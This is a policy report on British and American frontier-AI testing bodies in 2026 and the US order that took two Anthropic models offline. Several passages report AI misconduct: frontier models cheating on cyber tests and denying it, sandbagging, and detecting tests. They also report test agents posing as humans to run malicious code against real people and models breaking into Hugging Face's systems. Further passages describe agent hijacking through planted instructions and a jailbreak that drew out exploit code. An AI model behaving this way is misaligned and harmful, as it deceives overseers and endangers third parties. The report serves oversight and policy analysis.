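Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared people would use it to attack networks. The AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and published its results six days later in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

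Some of the tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model exploits a weakness in a system to find hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

A harder test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a different simulation, which involves industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

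AISI cautioned that its practice networks had no defenders and little defensive software, and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The results show that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended company once someone had given it a way in, but not that it could get through good defences.

The government used the information quickly. Two days after the results appeared, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, warned business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do work that once required rare expertise. Anthropic's own announcement would have given ministers some warning, but AISI's results meant they did not have to rely on the company's account.

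AISI does well on speed. The six days are counted from the announcement, not from the day AISI received the model, so the testing may have taken longer. Still, six days is much shorter than the seven or eight weeks that usually separate one record-holding model from the next. AISI and its American counterpart were also quick with Kimi K3, a Chinese model released on 16 July 2026, publishing a preliminary assessment on 23 July.

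The harder problem is that models outgrow the tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites sceptics who point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI tested GPT-5.5 within weeks and found that it could also finish one of the simulated attacks. A newer version of Mythos then completed both. Once every leading model passes a test, the test no longer distinguishes between them, and AISI has to build a harder one. AISI plans to build networks with active defenders and real-time monitoring, which takes much more work than writing questions.

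### Where the tests fall short

A test result is only useful if the model did the task as intended. In July 2026 AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five did so and that most would not admit it when asked. Cheating may make a model look better at hacking than it is. Models might also underperform on purpose. They can hide their abilities when researchers tell them to, and AISI's methods for detecting this worked less well on a larger model with a more complex task. By December 2025 AISI had found no model that hid its abilities without being told to.

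Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested. In April 2026, AISI placed an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, on its research platform. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research.

A worse incident followed that summer. During routine cyber tests, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unrequested, harmful actions against real people and organisations. One agent invented online identities to pose as a human and sought someone's approval to run malicious code on a live website, according to The Indian Express. The actions failed, and AISI stopped them and published an account in August. It deserves credit for that, but the agents should not have been able to reach real people from a test. In October AISI described security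 changes to its test systems and said that work remained. Testing dangerous models also requires containing them, which now takes up part of the institute's staff and money.

AISI sees little of what happens before a company offers a model for testing, and it receives no information on how companies train their leading models. OpenAI's models were running in an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and nobody outside the company could have objected beforehand. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several practices for managing them.

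AISI has some view of this stage. One of its teams attacks the systems companies use to monitor their own AI agents, to find out what those systems miss, but only when invited. *Towards technical best practice* offers to help developers agree on better methods and says that AISI does not seek to impose requirements on them.

### The loss of access in September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI, though American testers did receive it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that people in Britain began to fear that only Washington would review frontier AI.

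Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, also complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a parliamentary committee's request to meet and had then proposed a date when members were away. In a letter to Byrne that month, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and spoke daily with Anthropic and other companies.

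The Business Times reported in *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was in New York on 22 September to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States. That day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried.

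A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra and Mythos Preview, unless American agencies had already finished with them.

The companies restored access after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all the others, so Mythos 5.1 may have been among them. Narayan was confident about future access but told reporters that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported.

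Seventeen days is about a third of the usual interval between record-holding models, so the practical damage was probably small. It is more worrying that a request from another government was enough to take away AISI's permission, without anyone changing a law or breaking a contract. AISI had the same staff, budget and skills on 25 September as a month earlier, and had lost only that permission.

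### Living with other countries' models

Even with Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, Britain could not make the leading developers choose its testers over a request from the White House.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a state in this position cannot realistically train frontier models at the leaders' pace. The cost of doing so grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running frontier systems. They say a smaller state can instead control its data, its rules for using AI, and inference, which means running finished models on its own computers. They also recommend negotiating guarantees of access, having downloadable models as a fallback, pooling resources with other countries, and keeping skilled people.

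These suggestions help a hospital or a bank more than they help AISI. AISI can test open-weight models without permission, but in 2026 it found that the best of them performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that relied on them would learn what frontier models could do only after a similar delay. AISI could also pay for access to closed models after their release, but the safeguards would still be in place, and it would have no access to models that aren't sold to the public, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

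A guarantee of access would be better, if Britain could trust it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with GPS, which the United States kept the ability to cut off in a crisis. That possibility alone was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. An American order in June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide without warning, gives allies a more recent reason to doubt such a guarantee. But while Europe could afford Galileo, nobody in Europe is close to affording a rival to Anthropic.

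AI institutes have pooled their methods more than their other resources. AISI belongs to a network of ten institutes, including those of the United States, the European Union and Japan, which met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on good practice, according to the AI Security Institute (2026). Sharing methods saves the smaller members a lot of work, but it doesn't get them access to a model that Washington wants withheld, because belonging to the network doesn't make them any harder to refuse.

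Being useful may be Britain's best protection. Evaluators in several countries, including the United States, use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to build on this by helping British testing firms grow and researching ways to verify what AI systems and their developers are doing. They argue that AISI could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Their advice is sensible, but AISI was already very useful to the United States in September. That may be why the gap lasted only 17 days, though no public evidence settles it.

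Britain could also pass a law. In August Narayan defended the voluntary system without ruling out compulsory testing, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine reports that the government has since announced amendments to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses. A duty to report incidents would give officials information they now get only when a company volunteers it.

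A duty to submit models for testing would be harder to enforce. Britain could enforce it mainly by threatening to bar a company from the British market, which works only for products the company wants to sell there. Anthropic had not offered Mythos 5.1 to anyone outside the United States, so a rule about sales in Britain would not have given AISI access to it. Nor would such a rule cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

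### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants to address these limits through international agreement. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that AI was near a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. He relied on a letter from AISI, which called its conclusion highly uncertain. AISI also wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

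Britain will lead the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham hopes that its members will agree to a Manchester Compact on AI. He has proposed four principles:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
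- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The provision for independent experts would have mattered most in September, because US agreement to it would have made it more awkward for the White House to ask companies to shut out a foreign institute. However, "independent experts" could turn out to mean American ones. The disclosure provision could apply to models inside companies if the final text covers them. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

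Britain cannot get much of this without the United States, and President Trump has dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". China is also a member of the G20. Hornung reports in *Burnham* that when Burnham was asked whether Britain could bring the two countries together on supervising AI, he said it "feels challenging". Even a signed compact would be a political promise, with no inspectors or penalties unless its members added them.

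The leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*. If the recent pace continues, about seven new models will each have taken the lead by then, and AI will be able to complete cyber tasks about six times as long by itself. Burnham has conceded that the world cannot wait for the summit. Until then AISI will depend, as it has since 2023, on companies voluntarily giving it access and on the American government not objecting.

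## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Most frontier AI developers are American, so the United States, unlike Britain, does not have to test models that another country can withhold. Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets access to many models before release. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, people in the field widely regard its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. But CAISI has a small budget and no power over anyone, and in the summer of 2026 the administration made its biggest decisions about AI models with little regard for CAISI's tests.

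### Origins and mandate

President Biden's administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after his executive order on AI. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI on 3 June 2025. According to MeriTalk, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed "under the guise of national security", and said the centre would still hold AI systems to national security standards. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists its new tasks as helping companies write voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified tests of abilities that could threaten national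 security, and looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists five focus areas for the centre as of March 2026: deploying American AI securely, protecting it from adversaries, spreading AI through the economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking competition with China. So the same small staff has to promote American AI and find out what is wrong with it. The two jobs are often compatible, since customers have more reason to trust a tested product, but they conflict when a test result would embarrass a leading American company.

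The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that the order defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the old one.

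### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Sources put CAISI's 2026 funding at either $10 million or about $15 million. Both figures are right, but only the higher one includes part of a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects in federal agencies. Transformer splits the loan over two years, which adds $5 million to the annual figure.

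Whether the loan is counted also explains why two comparisons with Britain's AI Security Institute differ. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* leaves out the loan and puts the British institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's. Transformer includes the loan and finds that Britain spends almost six times as much. The $10 million figure, which excludes the loan, is better for judging capacity over several years because the loan will run out. It is also no more than the US institute's first budget, which EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* puts at $10 million in March 2024.

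Transformer adds that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, which implies that CAISI has about 30 people. If each of them used AI agents as heavily as the median OpenAI researcher, it would cost about $15 million a year at list prices, leaving no money for salaries.

Few people in Washington defend this level of funding. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee that CAISI would benefit from more resources. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican whose bill would put the centre into law, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

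### The testing agreements

The original institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit new instructions from Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan.

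The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do research with the companies. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which goes further than the unclassified work in Lutnick's 2025 list. Classified testing matters most for weapons, because an evaluator judging a model's advice on a nuclear or biological weapon has to know the right answer, which the government often keeps secret. A private testing firm would therefore struggle to do this work.

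By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, a respectable output for a staff of about 30. Some were of advanced models still unavailable to the public. Britain's institute counts models instead, and one model can go through several evaluations, so the two totals are hard to compare.

It is harder to tell whether those evaluations changed anything. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is only weak evidence that the British testers are better at finding flaws, because a company could not publish what CAISI had found in a classified test. The agreements do not require developers to fix what CAISI finds, and no law requires developers to sign one.

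### What a CAISI evaluation looks like

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them on 19 benchmarks with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so CAISI did not need the company's permission.

One test measured hijacking, in which an AI agent working on an ordinary task for a user follows planted instructions to do something harmful instead. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. In another test, which used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8%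 for the American models.

CAISI also found that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and that one American model performed similarly overall to the DeepSeek model at 35% lower cost.

The centre had instructions to promote American AI, so it had an obvious interest in these results. But the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to be explained by a biased choice of benchmark, and anyone can download the models and check. The jailbreak result is more useful to a business choosing a chatbot than to a security official, because a skilled attacker who has downloaded a model can remove its safeguards anyway.

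NIST reports that CAISI evaluated a newer Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. The White House began to take a closer interest in the centre the same month.

### How the centre lost its influence

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI in April, and the White House removed him four days later. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reported that some officials attributed the removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. A director who has just left a company has a conflict of interest when his staff test its models, but there are milder remedies than dismissal. The chair of Britain's institute dealt with his own conflict by selling his Anthropic shares.

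Chris Fall took over, and in May he announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. The department did not say why, but people familiar with the matter told the Journal that White House officials had ordered it taken down while they finished an executive order on AI security.

President Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The following week, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented the order. Asked about the halt, a White House spokeswoman said that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross, but did not explain the decision. In the autumn, the White House did not answer specific questions from AP about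 the centre.

The administration could have made a reasonable case for secrecy, since a detailed account of what a model can break into might help attackers choose their tools. But Britain's institute published its results on Claude Mythos Preview in April without revealing any attacks. A blanket halt on publication also removes the main way a body with no legal powers can pressure a company.

The halt did not cover everything CAISI publishes, although AP wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. In July, CAISI and Britain's institute released a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. In October, CAISI published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that take significant actions without being instructed to, written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, according to National Law Review's *When the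 AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. That month the company Scale released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, the first from its partnership with the centre (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). On 24 November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, meaning how much a model improves people's ability to do something (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). CAISI can still publish guidance on how to test models, but it has much less freedom to publish the results of testing American ones.

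CAISI's exclusion from decisions was a more serious loss. In June the Commerce Department's use of export controls led Anthropic to switch off Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and the investor David Sacks. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic on the Monday after the White House first responded to the model, but it was Bessent and Wiles who then pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic restore access. CAISI also played only a small part in the administration's decisions to delay and later approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

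The Commerce Department houses both CAISI and the officials who run export controls, but this closeness to legal power did not give CAISI much influence in June. No rule required those officials to read its results before they acted.

OpenAI sided with the centre and called that month for it to have more resources and responsibilities. The company may have been acting out of public spirit, but it also had a commercial reason to support CAISI. AI analysts told the Journal that national-security officials might slow the release of models they considered risky, whereas CAISI, which OpenAI already knew, could not hold up a release.

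*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. CAISI still had no permanent director in November. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, to help manage CAISI.

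### The AI Security and Innovation Act

No statute defines CAISI's purpose, which is one reason the White House could rearrange it so easily. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre and its duties into law and rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriation. If Congress appropriated the full amount, CAISI would have twice its regular funding, but only a third more than it has this year with the loan.

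Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient and wanted $100 million, about what Britain spends. But according to Transformer, a procedural rule keeps a bill from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which for CAISI is $20 million. A larger sum could have kept the bill from reaching a vote of the full House. Brian Babin, who chairs the Science Committee, supported more money but wanted to authorise the centre in a way that would not "undermine future progress on the bill". Obernolte withdrew his funding amendment, along with another that would have lifted a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. He conceded that nobody yet knew the right figure for the funding or the cap.

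The ceiling therefore had little to do with what CAISI needs. Authorising $100 million would not have committed Congress to spending more, since it would still have had to appropriate the money separately.

The House had not voted on the bill by 17 September, when Obernolte said it could become part of a combined AI bill in December (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In late November he still hoped to pass the wider package, which includes $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, before the new Congress meets on 3 January (Vedomosti (2026), in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*). Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires, and a sponsor has to reintroduce it.

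The prospects look poor, because Democrats will hold both chambers in January and have little reason to hurry through a Republican's version now. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also relays a report that Obernolte's Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, may go ahead with the package's main safety bill without him. But CAISI has support in both parties, and a new Congress could easily take the idea up again. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who may chair it next year, proposed that NIST write federal safety standards for the most dangerous systems (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

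Passing the act would make CAISI harder to abolish, and the added job security might attract people who saw what happened to Burns. But the act would mostly write into law what CAISI already does, and developers could still decline to hand over a model.

### Inside or outside NIST

The bill also requires a study of whether CAISI should move from NIST to another Commerce office or become a separate agency within the department. The draft Great American AI Act, the source of much of the wider package, would take CAISI out of NIST and have it license the private auditors of frontier developers. Some members of the Science Committee have considered moving CAISI to another department.

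One argument for moving CAISI out of Commerce is that the department's mission is to promote economic growth, which conflicts with finding dangerous flaws in profitable models. Other departments also have resources and expertise that CAISI needs. The Department of Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, the State Department has expertise in diplomacy, and the Department of War (formerly Defense) has expertise in military uses of AI. For a centre with about 30 people, using a national laboratory's computers and security clearances would help more than a modest budget increase.

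One advantage of housing CAISI in NIST is that NIST is a civilian agency and can publish. Analysts told the Journal that CAISI would probably share much less with the public and other researchers if security agencies gained more control. Companies may also be more willing to give a model without its safeguards to an agency that can't punish them. This second advantage would shrink if CAISI started licensing auditors.

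AP cites advocates of moving CAISI closer to the president, who think this could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, and critics, who fear that officials would alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. The record of 2026 supports the critics. The White House had already removed a director, taken down an announcement and stopped publication while CAISI was still formally part of NIST, and the centre's regular funding had not risen.

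The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would bypass CAISI by requiring developers to submit their most powerful models to the NSA before release (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The NSA has the money and the clearances, but CAISI has spent two years building relationships with the developers and learning how to test their models. Congress could combine these strengths by giving the NSA the legal power and requiring it to use CAISI's testers. If Congress creates a second testing team, both teams will have to recruit from the same few people.

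## The US order that took two AI models offline and the review system around it

President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on the day he returned to office, and for more than a year his administration resisted most proposals that might slow the industry. It changed course in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network in Britain's tests. Mythos Preview had also found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic shared the model only with organisations in Project Glasswing, which use it to find and fix software flaws.

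Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the change to Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The order that followed names neither model, but the timing fits that explanation. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) that it had been working with the government on the new policy for ten weeks. That work therefore began around 21 April, two weeks after the company announced Mythos Preview.

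Officials first considered a much stricter order than the one Trump signed. According to Tom's Hardware, an early draft would have made review before release compulsory, and in May Trump declined to sign a draft that would have given the government 90 days with each model. On 2 June he signed a voluntary version that reduced this to 30 days.

### Executive Order 14409

In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to build a review system. They were to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and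 can choose those partners together with the government.

Suppose a developer wants to give a new model to twenty banks on 1 October. If the developer takes part in the review, government testers can start work on 1 September. But the order has no rule for what happens if they find something alarming on 29 September, or for when the developer can release the model to the public.

The system selects models only by their hacking ability, so one that could help someone make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it, although Britain's institute tests for both dangers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other gaps in the order, which leaves "covered frontier model" undefined, provides no new money, and does not cover developers that decline to take part. The Treasury is supposed to run a new clearinghouse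 that coordinates the search for software flaws, but it had not specifically requested funds for one in its 2027 budget.

The choice of the NSA drew the most criticism. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) points out that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that companies cannot see or contest the benchmark, so the label "isn't voluntary at all" (Breaking Defense, 2026). He is right about models already on the market, which the NSA can test like any other customer. For an unreleased model, though, the NSA needs the developer's cooperation, and the order attaches no penalty to the label.

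A government can keep its methods secret and still publish the threshold that triggers them. De Mooy (2026) gives the example of encryption in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. For decades, American export rules stated key lengths in bits, so a company could tell from its own product whether the rules applied.

A threshold for AI is harder to write. The previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations used in training, a figure a developer knows before training starts. But a developer with better algorithms, or one that trains an existing model a little further, can produce a dangerous model while staying below that threshold. De Mooy therefore wants the government to publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and keep the tests classified. This seems right, because knowing that the NSA looks for models that can break into networks by themselves would not help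 anyone cheat on its benchmark.

The order also had defenders, including a commentator at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, who welcomed the classified benchmarks and closer coordination with industry as the start of a more systematic approach. That view was reasonable on 2 June. The order gave testing a regular place before release, and under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, which was what companies feared most.

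That clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 leaves every department's other legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

### The directive of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of Glasswing partners.

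Researchers at Amazon, which belongs to Glasswing and sells access to Claude through its cloud business, found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials, and a "frenzied process" followed inside the administration.

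Anthropic received a letter from the government at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. Officials did not publish it, so the main first-hand account is Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day. By that account, the letter required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. It cited national security but did not specify the concern. *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, called this the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to the AP's questions.

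The export rule applies to people inside the United States because American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). If using Fable counts as receiving the technology, a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office needs a licence to use a model she helped to build.

Anthropic could not apply the rule to foreigners alone because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address only shows roughly where a user is. So Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Reddie remarks that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, and Americans who lost access had reason to complain to Washington. But to keep the service running, Anthropic would have had to guess who was foreign and risk breaking the law with each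 wrong guess.

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. The order was meant to protect computer systems, but it also took Mythos 5 away from Glasswing partners, who were defending those systems. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding vulnerabilities than any other model. Older Claude models kept working. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch".

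### What the government feared

The administration said that hostile actors might jailbreak the models. Sobhan adds that officials worried about misuse by military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries, and that CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When the company tried the tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to those models can repeat the test.

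*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions reporting that officials also acted because they believed a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Such a group might reverse-engineer the model or train another one to imitate it. The reporting relies on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

If true, it would explain two features of the directive that the jailbreak does not. The directive barred only foreigners, although an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can. It also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable, so a way around Fable's safeguards is little evidence of how dangerous Mythos 5 is. But both features could also have a more mundane explanation. Export law, which is about foreigners, may have been the only legal tool officials could use in a day, and the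 two versions share one underlying model. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without the letter.

Anthropic's defence assumes that a government should restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do. Hoefer calls this an incremental-risk approach. Under a capability-based approach, a dangerous ability is enough to justify control, whether or not other models share it. This approach has some merit, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, so the approach could justify restricting almost any of them.

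On the public evidence, the incremental approach gives the better answer in this case. Barring foreigners from Fable did little to deny them an ability they could get from Kimi K2.7. The capability-based argument is stronger for Mythos 5, whose hacking abilities were unusual, but Anthropic had already restricted access to it.

Officials need to know what every other leading model can do to apply the incremental approach, but they need to examine only one model to apply the capability-based approach. Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards the capability-based approach, whether or not it is right, because it is easier to administer. If they do, a shortage of expertise could lead a government to restrict more models than it needs to.

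### Eighteen days of negotiation

Talks between Anthropic and the administration ended on 15 June with the controls still in place, according to a Wired report relayed by The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the controls. In a letter that Reddie quotes, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees.

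The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Nobody published the criteria for inclusion. De Mooy calls this industrial policy without accountability, which is a fair complaint because a security firm on the list could use Mythos 5 while its competitors had neither access nor a way to apply for it.

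Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned to users the next day. Sobhan reports the letter's conditions from a copy that Reuters saw. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments.

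Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks forbidden requests. It stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that testers at CAISI, which otherwise played a minor part in these events, examined the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, the shutdown resulted in one narrow repair to a system that was already good.

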